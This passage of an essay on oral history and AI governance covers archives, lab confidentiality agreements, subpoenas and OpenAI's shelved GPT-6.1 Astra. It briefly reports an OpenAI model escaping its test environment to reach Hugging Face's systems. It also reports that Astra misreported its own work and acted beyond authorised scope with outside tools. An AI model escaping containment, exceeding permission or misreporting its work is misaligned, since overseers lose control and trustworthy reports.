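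Arthur Schlesinger, the historian and former Kennedy aide, reported Gribkov's claims in The New York Review of Books. Mark Kramer, a specialist on the Soviet military at Brown University, objected in a letter that Gribkov had presented no documents. He doubted that Khrushchev, who feared nuclear war, would have let a local commander start one. Kramer also listened to the Russian tapes and found that some Americans had gone beyond what Gribkov said. Gribkov had said that the warheads were 250 to 300 kilometres from their intended sites, and had never claimed that they were mounted on their rockets.

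Schlesinger replied that none of the Cubans in Havana had challenged Gribkov, though they were in a position to know. This is weak support, because Moscow need not have told Cuban officials what orders it gave Soviet commanders. His better evidence was a Soviet General Staff assessment that Bruce Allyn, a colleague of Kramer's at Brown, had since found in Moscow. It stated that the commander in Cuba could decide to use tactical nuclear weapons as an exception if he could not get instructions from the defence ministry.

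Researchers spent the next two decades finding and translating more Soviet records. The National Security Archive (2013) used them to count 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. The last left Cuba on 1 December 1962. Gribkov was therefore right that the weapons were there, and Kramer had been too sceptical on that point.

Gribkov's claim about permission to fire is still in dispute. Staff at the defence ministry drafted an order dated 8 September 1962 that would have let commanders use the weapons against an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow, but the minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. Gribkov and other veterans maintained that Malinovsky had given the same instructions orally before the commanders left. On 27 October, at the height of the crisis, Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use of the weapons without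 its permission.

The Archive treats the cable as indirect support for Gribkov's account, since the leadership would have had less reason to forbid something its commanders did not think they could do. But a worried government might have sent the same cable to commanders who had never had permission. The documents show that the weapons were there, that the commanders were physically able to fire them, and that Moscow forbade it on 27 October. The claim that the commanders had earlier oral permission rests on the veterans' word, and the veterans may have discussed it among themselves for years.

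The Archive's 2013 summary appears to say that Gribkov presented the unsigned draft in Havana, but Kramer wrote within months of the conference that Gribkov had presented nothing there. Kramer had studied the tapes, so the draft probably came to light later and the summary combined two occasions.

Another claim that rests largely on one witness came out at the 2002 conference. Vadim Orlov had served on the Soviet submarine B-59, which an American destroyer had tried to force to the surface on 27 October 1962. *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba* reports that he described men fainting from lack of oxygen and officers shouting at the captain to sink the American ship. Soviet records confirm that the submarines in the area carried nuclear torpedoes, but what the officers shouted is known mainly from Orlov.

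### Witness seminars and presidential interviews

Witness seminars bring together people involved in the same event, usually without a thick briefing book or participants from a hostile side. The Institute of Contemporary British History developed the format for political history. Queen Mary University of London's *What is a Witness Seminar* describes a meeting where several people discuss, debate and even disagree about their memories.

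The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, has supported the longest series. Tilli Tansey, who ran the seminars from 1993, told Times Higher Education that everyday things are often missing from history. Her team taped each discussion and published the transcript. Every volume is free to download, and the team deposited its working papers at the Wellcome Library, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Wellcome Witnesses Volumes*. The papers include records of seminars that the organisers judged unsuitable for publication, according to Wellcome Collection's *Wellcome Witnesses to Twentieth Century Medicine Seminars*, so future historians can study those too.

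The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine has used the format to document government decisions, including how the National Health Service shared money between regions and how ministers reorganised London's hospitals in the 1990s. LSHTM's *Witness seminars* points out that eminent politicians and scientists take part, which sets the format apart from mainstream oral history. Eminent people may also be reluctant to contradict one another in a group, and a junior civil servant may be even more reluctant.

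The Miller Center at the University of Virginia, which began its presidential programme in 1981, avoids that problem by interviewing former White House staff individually. Its scholars prepare in depth. Its *About the Barack Obama Oral History Project* attributes the quality of the results partly to confidentiality and delayed release. Interviewees clear their transcripts before publication, as Edinburgh's narrators did.

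The center's interviews have taken years to release. It began interviewing George H. W. Bush's officials in 1999, six years after he left office, and released the collection in October 2011. Some officials had returned to government when his son became president, and others were wary of speaking freely after the 11 September attacks, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Miller Center releases oral history of 41st president*. The center expected to conduct about 100 interviews for the George W. Bush collection in roughly five years. It interviewed 77 officials, and the University of Virginia announced the first 43 interviews after ten years' work. The center has since opened an Obama collection with interviews of 37 officials.

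| | Critical oral history | Witness seminar | Miller Center interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Former officials from opposing sides | People involved in one event, usually on broadly the same side | One former official at a time |
| Who questions them | Scholars and the other officials | A chair and the other witnesses | A team of scholars |
| Use of documents | Central, before and during the meeting | Background for the organisers | Preparation by the interviewers |
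| Typical size | 44 people in Havana in 1992 | One group in one room | 50 officials and about 425 hours for George H. W. Bush |
| Time from event to publication | More than 25 years for the missile crisis | Often 10 to 20 years or more | About 10 to 20 years after the president leaves office |

Group interviews expose disagreement better than private ones, but people are more likely to make sensitive admissions in private. An official might tell an archivist, under a ten-year embargo, that a minister did not understand a bill, but few would say so in front of the minister. A project on AI governance could record private interviews now and hold the group interview once the documents are public.

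### Three decisions about AI

Governments have made most of their decisions about advanced AI since 2023, so most of the people involved are alive and many remember the details. Government documents are much harder to get. The historian Brad Simpson has asked how scholars can study homeland security when governments will never declassify most of the evidence, and the American Historical Association suggests oral history as one of the few answers. AI policy is more open than counter-terrorism, but its records also have important gaps.

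The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It published summaries of the discussions and the declaration agreed by 28 countries and the European Union. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the departments that organised the summit, but they can withhold papers that concern policymaking or could harm relations with other states. Departments normally have to transfer the files they select for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, so historians may have to wait until 2043 for the main files. Neither the Act nor the transfer rule covers the companies that attended.

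The published papers do not make clear what those companies promised. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several had not yet done so. Those developers may have broken a promise or made a vaguer one than Sunak described. Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, who prepared the summit for Sunak, could discuss this in a witness seminar with the companies' negotiators.

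The EU's AI Act has a longer paper trail. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added such rules during negotiations, which reached a political agreement in December 2023. Under the final text, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The public can read the opening positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the member states, and can request other documents under Regulation 1049/2001. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Parliament could not refuse, as a general rule, to release the column of a negotiating table that shows provisional compromises. The EU institutions open their historical archives after 30 years.

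A table of compromises records what each side accepted, but seldom who first suggested a number or which alternatives the negotiators rejected. Interviewers should ask them where the 10²⁵ threshold came from. Carme Artigas led the negotiations for the member states, and Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led them for the Parliament. The organisers would also need officials from France, Germany and Italy, whose governments had argued in November 2023 for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models. This dispute suits critical oral history because it had opposing sides, a definite end and many documents.

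California state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The legislature's website has every version of the bill, the staff analyses and the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic published letters about the bill, and Newsom published a veto message. It is harder to find out what persuaded him, because the California Public Records Act exempts correspondence with the governor's office, and a separate law on the legislature's records exempts members' correspondence.

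Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so what happens to his papers is an urgent question. State law sends his records to the State Archives and lets him close many of them for 50 years or until his death, whichever is later. He cannot close the files on bills that both houses passed, and the SB 1047 file should include any advice from state agencies about the bill. His office's exchanges with companies and investors may be in other files. An interviewer could ask his staff who contacted them in September 2024 and where they kept the letters.

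No archive appears to have announced an oral history of any of these three decisions. The film-maker Michaël Trazzi interviewed people involved in the fight over SB 1047 for a documentary released in 2025, and his unedited footage would be worth depositing in an archive. The California State Archives has a programme for interviewing state officials, and the Institute for Government, a British think tank, interviews former ministers. Both could add questions about AI at little cost. Company staff would be harder to recruit, because some have signed agreements that restrict what they can say.

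### An agreement reported by one official

Talks between the United States and China in November 2026 left a much thinner record. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. No written statement released after the talks contains such an agreement.

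AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Bessent describes the agreement in several ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI), that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. These are different commitments, since an automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not one about launching major operations.

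The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. It also reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so Xinhua did record agreement when it wanted to. China may have regarded Xi's remark as a general wish that Bessent then presented as a deal, or it may have accepted the deal and preferred not to publish it.

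News coverage adds little independent evidence, because reports like Udinmwen (2026) and Reuters' rely on the same CNBC interview and so count as one source. Udinmwen's headline, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, states Bessent's claim as fact, although Udinmwen notes in the article that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's record offers some support. In May 2026 he said that the two countries had agreed to open a dialogue on AI safety but gave no details, according to *For Trump in China, a tonal shift yields few results* (2026). In September both governments put a dialogue in writing, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which match closely. The American text uses "SI" instead of "AI" and promises the next exchange "by" November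 instead of "in" November. But Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that China had not confirmed another American announcement, a White House statement that China would buy over $17 billion of American farm products a year.

After President Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House issued a statement that both leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. Trump and Xi may have repeated this narrower point in Shenzhen, and Bessent may have extended it to all military decisions. Only people who were there, or their notes, could show whether that happened.

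Bessent was in the meeting. AiF's *Раскрыты имена чиновников, сопровождавших Трампа на встрече с Си Цзиньпином* (2026) lists him with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Life.ru's *Рубио, Бессент и Ван И за одним столом* (2026), which takes its names from a broadcast, also lists China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. That article's picture is an illustration made with ChatGPT, so a historian who wants to know who sat at the table should find the broadcast. Cameras usually leave after the opening remarks, and the two leaders may also have talked without their ministers.

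| Witness | What they could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Whether he heard the exchange himself, and which of his wordings is closest to it | He has publicly called it an achievement |
| Rubio and Lutnick | Whether the subject came up in front of the delegations | They serve the same president and may have heard Bessent's version since |
| Wang Yi | Whether China considers itself committed | He is unlikely to depart from the official account |
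| Interpreters and note-takers | The words used in each language | Their governments may forbid them to speak |
| Officials in the AI dialogue | Whether anyone had drafted the wording beforehand | They may not have been in Shenzhen |
| Military planners in both countries | Whether they received new instructions afterwards | They know nothing of the conversation itself |

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' trade teams also discussed AI in September, so trade negotiators may know how the idea began. An interviewer should wait until the end of the interview to share Bessent's words. It would also help to ask an American and a Chinese interpreter how they translated "involved", since the word could describe a human who approves a strike or one who only watches it.

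The best confirmation would be the notes each government took during the meeting, particularly if the two sets agree. Talking points written beforehand would show what a delegation planned to raise, but not whether it did. An order to the armed forces that cited the Shenzhen meeting would show that one government took the agreement seriously. A draft order, like Malinovsky's unsigned one, would establish much less.

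These records will take years to appear. The public can start requesting a president's White House papers five years after he leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034, and classified papers can stay closed for longer. Bessent's department is subject to the Freedom of Information Act now, though it can refuse to release classified notes. The records may also have gaps, as The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Trump had taken his interpreter's notes after a 2017 meeting with Vladimir Putin. China's archives law opens state files after 25 years in principle, with exceptions for national security.

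Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text on military AI there would show what both governments accepted in December, but would not prove that they had agreed on it in November. Interviewers should try to record Bessent and his colleagues before any such text appears, under an embargo if necessary, because its wording may shape what they remember of Shenzhen.

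A conference that includes both sides is further off. Mikhail Gorbachev was glad to host one in Moscow 26 years after the missile crisis, when he was opening up Soviet history, and Gribkov spoke only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Until Chinese participants can speak as freely, a historian can write that Bessent reported an agreement on 20 November 2026 and that the Chinese account of the meeting does not include it.

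## Confidentiality agreements, subpoenas and sealed interviews

Classification rules limit what Bessent and the interpreters in Shenzhen can tell a historian. Contracts with employers are mostly what limit staff of frontier labs, and many of these contracts still apply after staff leave.

### Contracts, equity and share sales

New employees usually sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, which covers almost everything the company has not published. Under trade-secret law, a company can also sue a former employee who reveals a trade secret, such as the mix of data in a training run. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

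Historians want to know who argued for a delay and why others disagreed, and seldom need details of how the model was trained. Such discussions are rarely trade secrets, but confidentiality agreements usually cover them. These agreements generally forbid disclosure to anyone outside the company, so a narrator could breach one by speaking to an interviewer, even if the archive then closed the recording for thirty years.

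A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is based on public facts. Companies have a strong means of enforcing it because they pay staff partly in equity. Equity consists of shares or similar units that employees earn, or "vest", by staying for a set time. Business Insider's *documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024) explains that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. The threat of losing that equity can deter people more than a lawsuit would.

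Selling shares to the public brings further restrictions. Before a company's first public sale, US securities law limits what it can say to promote the shares, so its lawyers usually tell staff to avoid interviews. Once the shares are trading, Regulation FD bars executives from giving important unpublished information to investors and analysts before the public. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, so it should not prevent a closed interview, though a cautious company lawyer may still refuse one. A listing also helps historians, because public companies must file regular reports on their finances, main risks and important contracts.

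### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to her summary, reproduced in Willison (2024), it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

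Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known what was happening. Vox then published company papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity and carried Altman's signature. The signature shows that he approved the papers, but executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so it doesn't settle what he knew. An interviewer could put that question to the staff who sent the agreements to departing employees.

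Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. In a statement quoted by Quartz, the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses unless they were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual clauses, and they also attended the meetings that historians most want to know about. The announcement concerned criticism and equity, so former staff still had to keep the company's secrets.

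Given this history, some people who left OpenAI before May 2024 and stayed silent may have been protecting their savings, while others may have had no complaints. Miles Brundage left in October 2024, after the change, and criticised the company's account of GPT-2 in March 2025. His case shows that a former employee could by then speak out under his own name, though one case can't show that the change was the reason.

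What a former employee can say in 2026 therefore depends on when they left and what they signed, so an interviewer should ask about both before recording. The employee and the company may also disagree about why the employee left. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections or concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and an interviewer who recorded only one side would know little more.

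### Why whistleblower law rarely covers a historian

Whistleblower laws override some of these contracts, but only for certain reports to certain people. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report that a company has violated the law's requirements. Only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The institute notes that it is unclear exactly who belongs to this second group.

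The risk must also be catastrophic, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Employees can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This list does not include historians or journalists.

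SB 53 creates records that historians will want. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. These updates document safety disputes as they happen, but the companies hold them.

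The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers former employees and contractors, among others, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of that Act. The directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on their report or the public is in imminent danger. But the person must have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law, so an account of how managers lawfully chose between two release dates would not qualify.

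Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons are among the sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025. In June 2026 they proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the proposal stronger than SB 53 because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring a catastrophe or a broken law. They give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

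The bill would still not help a historian much, since it protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. Two existing federal rules have similar limits. US trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from contacting it about possible securities violations. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

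Whistleblower laws are meant to prevent harm, so they are most useful while someone can still act on a warning. Oral history interviews usually happen later and cover decisions that were mostly legal, some of them sensible. A narrator who wants to describe a present danger should talk to a lawyer about making a protected report before giving an interview.

### The Belfast Project

The Belfast Project at Boston College promised more secrecy than it could deliver. It recorded interviews with people who had fought in the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that began in the late 1960s. The First Circuit's *In re* (2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Boston, describes how the project worked.

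The journalist Ed Moloney proposed and directed the project, which ran from 2001 to 2006. Anthony McIntyre, a historian and former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed 26 republicans, who wanted to end British rule. The collection also included interviews with 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups and one law enforcement officer.

Before the interviews began, Robert O'Neill, the head of the college's Burns Library, warned Moloney that he could not guarantee the college would be able to refuse a court order. Moloney's contract with the college therefore required a guarantee to each narrator only "to the extent American law allows". The agreements that the narrators signed omitted those words. Under those agreements, the tapes would stay closed until the narrator's death unless the narrator approved their use, and the narrator held "the ultimate power of release".

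As a further precaution, the project's leaders gave each narrator a code letter, and only O'Neill and Moloney could see the key. They also kept the interviews in Boston because they thought Belfast was unsafe.

In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two narrators who had died, Brendan Hughes and David Ervine. News reports also revealed that Dolours Price, a former IRA member who was still alive, had given interviews and admitted involvement in the killing of Jean McConville. The IRA had abducted McConville, a Belfast mother, in 1972, hidden her body, and denied any part in her death for more than 25 years.

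British authorities investigating the murder asked the United States for help under a treaty between the two countries. In May 2011 a US commissioner sent Boston College subpoenas for the interviews with Hughes and Price. The college handed over Hughes's tapes because his death had ended his control of them, but it contested the subpoena for Price's. In August the commissioner subpoenaed every interview with information about McConville's abduction and death. A federal judge read the interviews in private and ordered the college to hand over Price's, and later 85 others.

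Moloney and McIntyre tried to stop the handover, but the First Circuit ruled against them in July 2012. Boston College had more success with its own appeal, *In re* (2013). The court rejected the government's argument that judges had no power to review such subpoenas for relevance, and cut the number of interviews to be handed over from 85 to 11. The lower court had ordered the release of 42 interviews with a narrator called Z, although only two of them were relevant. The 2013 ruling wrongly dates McConville's disappearance to 1974.

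Historians quoted in Times Higher Education's *Win for History Scholars* welcomed the reduction, because the breadth of the request had alarmed them as much as the request itself. But the college still had to hand over interviews from living people who had expected to control them. In 2014 it offered to return recordings to narrators who asked. This kept the original promise as far as the college still could, but it meant losing part of the archive.

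### The tapes in court

Prosecutors in Northern Ireland charged Ivor Bell, a former senior IRA member, with encouraging McConville's murder, and said he was Z. In *R v Ivor Bell* (2019), the Belfast Crown Court judge, John O'Hara, found the evidence that Bell was Z overwhelming. Despite the code letter, Z had revealed his identity on tape by talking about his divorce, an arrest, a brother called Billy and a prison term with Gerry Adams, who later led the republican party Sinn Féin. He also called himself Ivor several times.

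O'Hara nevertheless excluded the tapes. He accepted that the promise of secrecy might have freed Bell to tell the truth, but thought it might equally have freed him "to lie, to distort, to exaggerate, to blame and to mislead". Bell and McIntyre were both hostile to Adams, who has always denied any part in the killing. O'Hara found that McIntyre had led Bell to speak against Adams. After one conversation between the two men with the recorder off, Bell changed his account of Adams's role in the decision to hide the body.

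Boston College never set up the committee meant to oversee the interviews, and Kevin O'Neill, a historian there, testified that colleagues excluded him after he raised concerns in about 2001. Bell had dementia, so the jury was deciding only whether he had done the acts alleged. On 17 October 2019 it acquitted him on the judge's direction. Prosecutors had offered no further evidence, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell*, and could not appeal because the hearing was not a full criminal trial. McIntyre welcomed the result and told The Heights, the college's student newspaper, that the project had been an important and valuable archive.

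O'Hara was applying the rules of a criminal trial, and historians can use evidence that a jury is not allowed to hear. Kevin O'Neill thought the tapes he had heard in 2001 were flawed but still showed how young people came to join the violence. He considered the two interviews used against Bell much more compromised. Secrecy had not made those interviews reliable. Historians should be equally wary of an interview in which a former lab employee and a sympathetic critic of the lab discuss an executive they both dislike.

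### What American courts protect

US law gives oral historians no equivalent of attorney-client privilege. In the 2012 Belfast ruling, the First Circuit relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that reporters must answer a grand jury's relevant questions even if they have promised a source confidentiality. The First Circuit held that academic researchers have no stronger claim to confidentiality than reporters, and that a clearer warning to the narrators would not have changed that. One of the three judges, Juan Torruella, agreed with the result reluctantly. He argued that researchers do have some constitutional protection, but that the Supreme Court had already found it too weak to block a criminal investigation.

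Courts give researchers more protection in civil cases. The closest precedent for a history of AI companies is the First Circuit's *In Re* (1998), usually known as *Cusumano v. Microsoft*. The business scholars Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of Netscape, whose web browser competed with Microsoft's. Microsoft was defending an antitrust case and wanted the scholars' tapes, notes and transcripts to show that Netscape had damaged itself. The court weighed Microsoft's need against the harm to research and refused to order the scholars to hand over the material.

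Microsoft lost partly because the scholars had named their sources in the manuscript of their book, so the company could have questioned those people directly. A subpoena might therefore be more likely to succeed against a historian who hides narrators' names. The scholars were also outsiders to the lawsuit and were preparing to publish. A court might give less protection to an archive that intends to keep its recordings closed for decades. Even in this 1998 case, the trial judge offered to examine particular items if the book conflicted with other evidence.

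OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, which is in a different federal circuit. In 1993 a federal judge in Washington state, in the same circuit as California, jailed doctoral candidate Rik Scarce for five months because he refused to testify to a grand jury about his interviews with an animal rights activist, according to AJR's *The Press & the Law*. Disputes over AI have so far been mostly civil, so researchers would usually have the benefit of a balancing test. A criminal investigation into a cyberattack or fraud could remove most of that benefit.

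FindLaw's *Countering the Excessive Subpoena for Scholarly Research* advises researchers to write a memo at the start of a project explaining why it could not go ahead without confidentiality. A judge is more likely to believe that explanation if it predates the subpoena. Some archivists want the law to recognize an "archival privilege". After the Belfast subpoenas, *Archives Beyond the Pale* (George, 2013) asked whether the profession should seek one or avoid the idea. Until a legislature creates such a privilege, no archive can honestly promise a narrator that a closed interview will stay closed.

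### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A project can be subpoenaed without being involved in a lawsuit. In August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas on the AI safety non-profit Encode, one addressed to the group and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). In Calvin's account, reproduced in *OpenAI #15* (thezvi), a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

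The subpoenas were part of the litigation between OpenAI and Musk. OpenAI asked for documents about any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and about Encode's communications with him and with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. He also said that OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode supported, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

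Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the accusation of intimidation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He described delivery by a sheriff as standard procedure and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it fitted with other standards. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so questions about its links to him are reasonable. Kwon's explanation accounts less well for OpenAI's request for information about Encode's lobbying on a state law.

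NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, founder of one of them, The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know every former employee the group had spoken to and what the group had told them. A lawyer could make the same demand of an oral history project on OpenAI, which would have names, dates and recordings to hand over.

A party's lawyer usually writes the subpoena in a civil case, and the recipient can object and let a judge decide whether to enforce it. A court may therefore make a historian disclose less than a company's lawyers request. Answering a subpoena still takes time and incurs legal fees that a small archive may not be able to afford. Taking money from a lab's competitor would also give lawyers a reason to ask about a project's files, so the choice of funder affects narrators' safety.

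### Five ways to protect an interview

Archivists can offer narrators several kinds of protection, and each has a cost for historians.

| Protection | What it helps against | Cost to the historical record | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Publicity and retaliation while careers are at stake | Other witnesses may die before anyone can compare accounts | A court can order the archive to open the interview |
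| Anonymity | Retaliation by an employer who reads the transcript | Readers can't judge how the narrator knew, or spot a common source | The story itself identifies the narrator |
| Deposit abroad | Private lawsuits in the narrator's own country | Harder access for scholars too | A treaty request, or an order to someone at home who controls a copy |
| Leaving topics out | Breach of contract, and any later subpoena on that topic | The decision itself may be missing | The narrator strays into the topic, or forgets the details before it is safe to talk |
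| Legal review before deposit | Accidental disclosure of secrets, and libel | Lawyers may cut the frankest passages | The uncut recording still exists |

The Belfast narrators' embargoes ended at death, so Hughes's tapes became available while other people from the conflict were still open to prosecution. A fixed end date avoids this, but it may fall in the middle of a lawsuit. The agreement could set a date and let the archive extend it by a limited period if litigation over the same events is still going on. The archive should also close the catalogue entry, or at least keep it vague, because news that an interview exists can be enough to prompt a subpoena, as it was with Price.

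A long embargo helps more with trade secrets than with other confidential information. Details of how a lab trained a model may be worthless to competitors in ten years, and information with no commercial value is no longer a trade secret. But under US federal law, the time limit for a trade-secret claim starts when the company discovers the disclosure or should have discovered it, so if the secret still has value, the company may be able to sue when the interview opens.

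Anonymity works better for the opinions Gates collected than for accounts of decisions. A researcher who says that models may resist being switched off could be any of thousands, but an account of a five-person release meeting narrows the narrator to five people. An archivist can remove the identifying details, but these include the narrator's job and role in the meeting, which historians need to judge the account. Recording the name and sealing the whole interview is usually better than publishing an account that nobody can trace.

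Depositing an interview abroad mainly makes it harder for private parties to obtain. A company suing in California can't simply send a subpoena to a British library, and British courts restrict broad American requests for documents. Prosecutors can use treaties, as they did to seek the Belfast tapes, which had been sent abroad for safety. A narrator who keeps a copy at home, or has the right to demand one, may also have to produce it. The Belfast clause giving narrators final say over release could have exposed them to such demands.

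Of the five options, only leaving a topic out keeps it off the recording altogether. But the narrator's memory fades in the meantime, and Hirst and colleagues found that most forgetting happens in the first year. The interviewer can limit the loss by noting on the recording that the narrator declined to discuss a subject and why, provided the note reveals nothing confidential, so that a later interviewer knows what to return to once the agreement expires. Private notes are a risky substitute because lawyers can obtain them, as Musk's lawyers did with Brockman's diary.

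The narrator needs their own lawyer for legal review, because the archive's lawyer represents the archive. Attorney-client privilege covers that lawyer's advice to the narrator but not the interview. Editors should mark every cut so that readers know something is missing. The archive must decide before any dispute whether to keep the uncut recording, since destroying it after a subpoena arrives could be a crime.

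None of these measures gives a narrator permission to speak, which only the company can grant. Cusumano and Yoffie got Netscape's permission by signing a non-disclosure agreement. It let them disclose proprietary information only under a court order, and only after giving Netscape notice and a chance to object. In return they interviewed more than 40 people, but a Netscape official sat in on the interviews. After a set number of years, a lab could instead release named staff from their confidentiality duties for one decision, excluding trade secrets, and let an outside archive choose the questions.

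## Recording one release decision by professional standards

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The decision is recent enough that a historian following the Oral History Association's best practices could interview nearly everyone involved while they still remember the details.

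### What is public about GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) broke the news in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September. OpenAI had hoped to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

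Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, because it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The other reports add little independent evidence. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) summarises Zeff's story. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation and a statement from Jain, so nearly everything public about the test results comes from Jain. It also repeats OpenAI's description of "the Astra model" as state of the art in several fields. OpenAI probably wrote that about GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor,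 so an interviewer should check which model each document and narrator refers to.

OpenAI had already slowed some work that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training after one of its models reached Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work while it and Anthropic prepared for expected share sales. A share sale could have influenced the September decision in either direction, since a new model would bring in revenue but a serious accident could put off investors. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI discussed this.

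Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. "Seemingly" is sensible because it isn't clear whether OpenAI consulted any government first.

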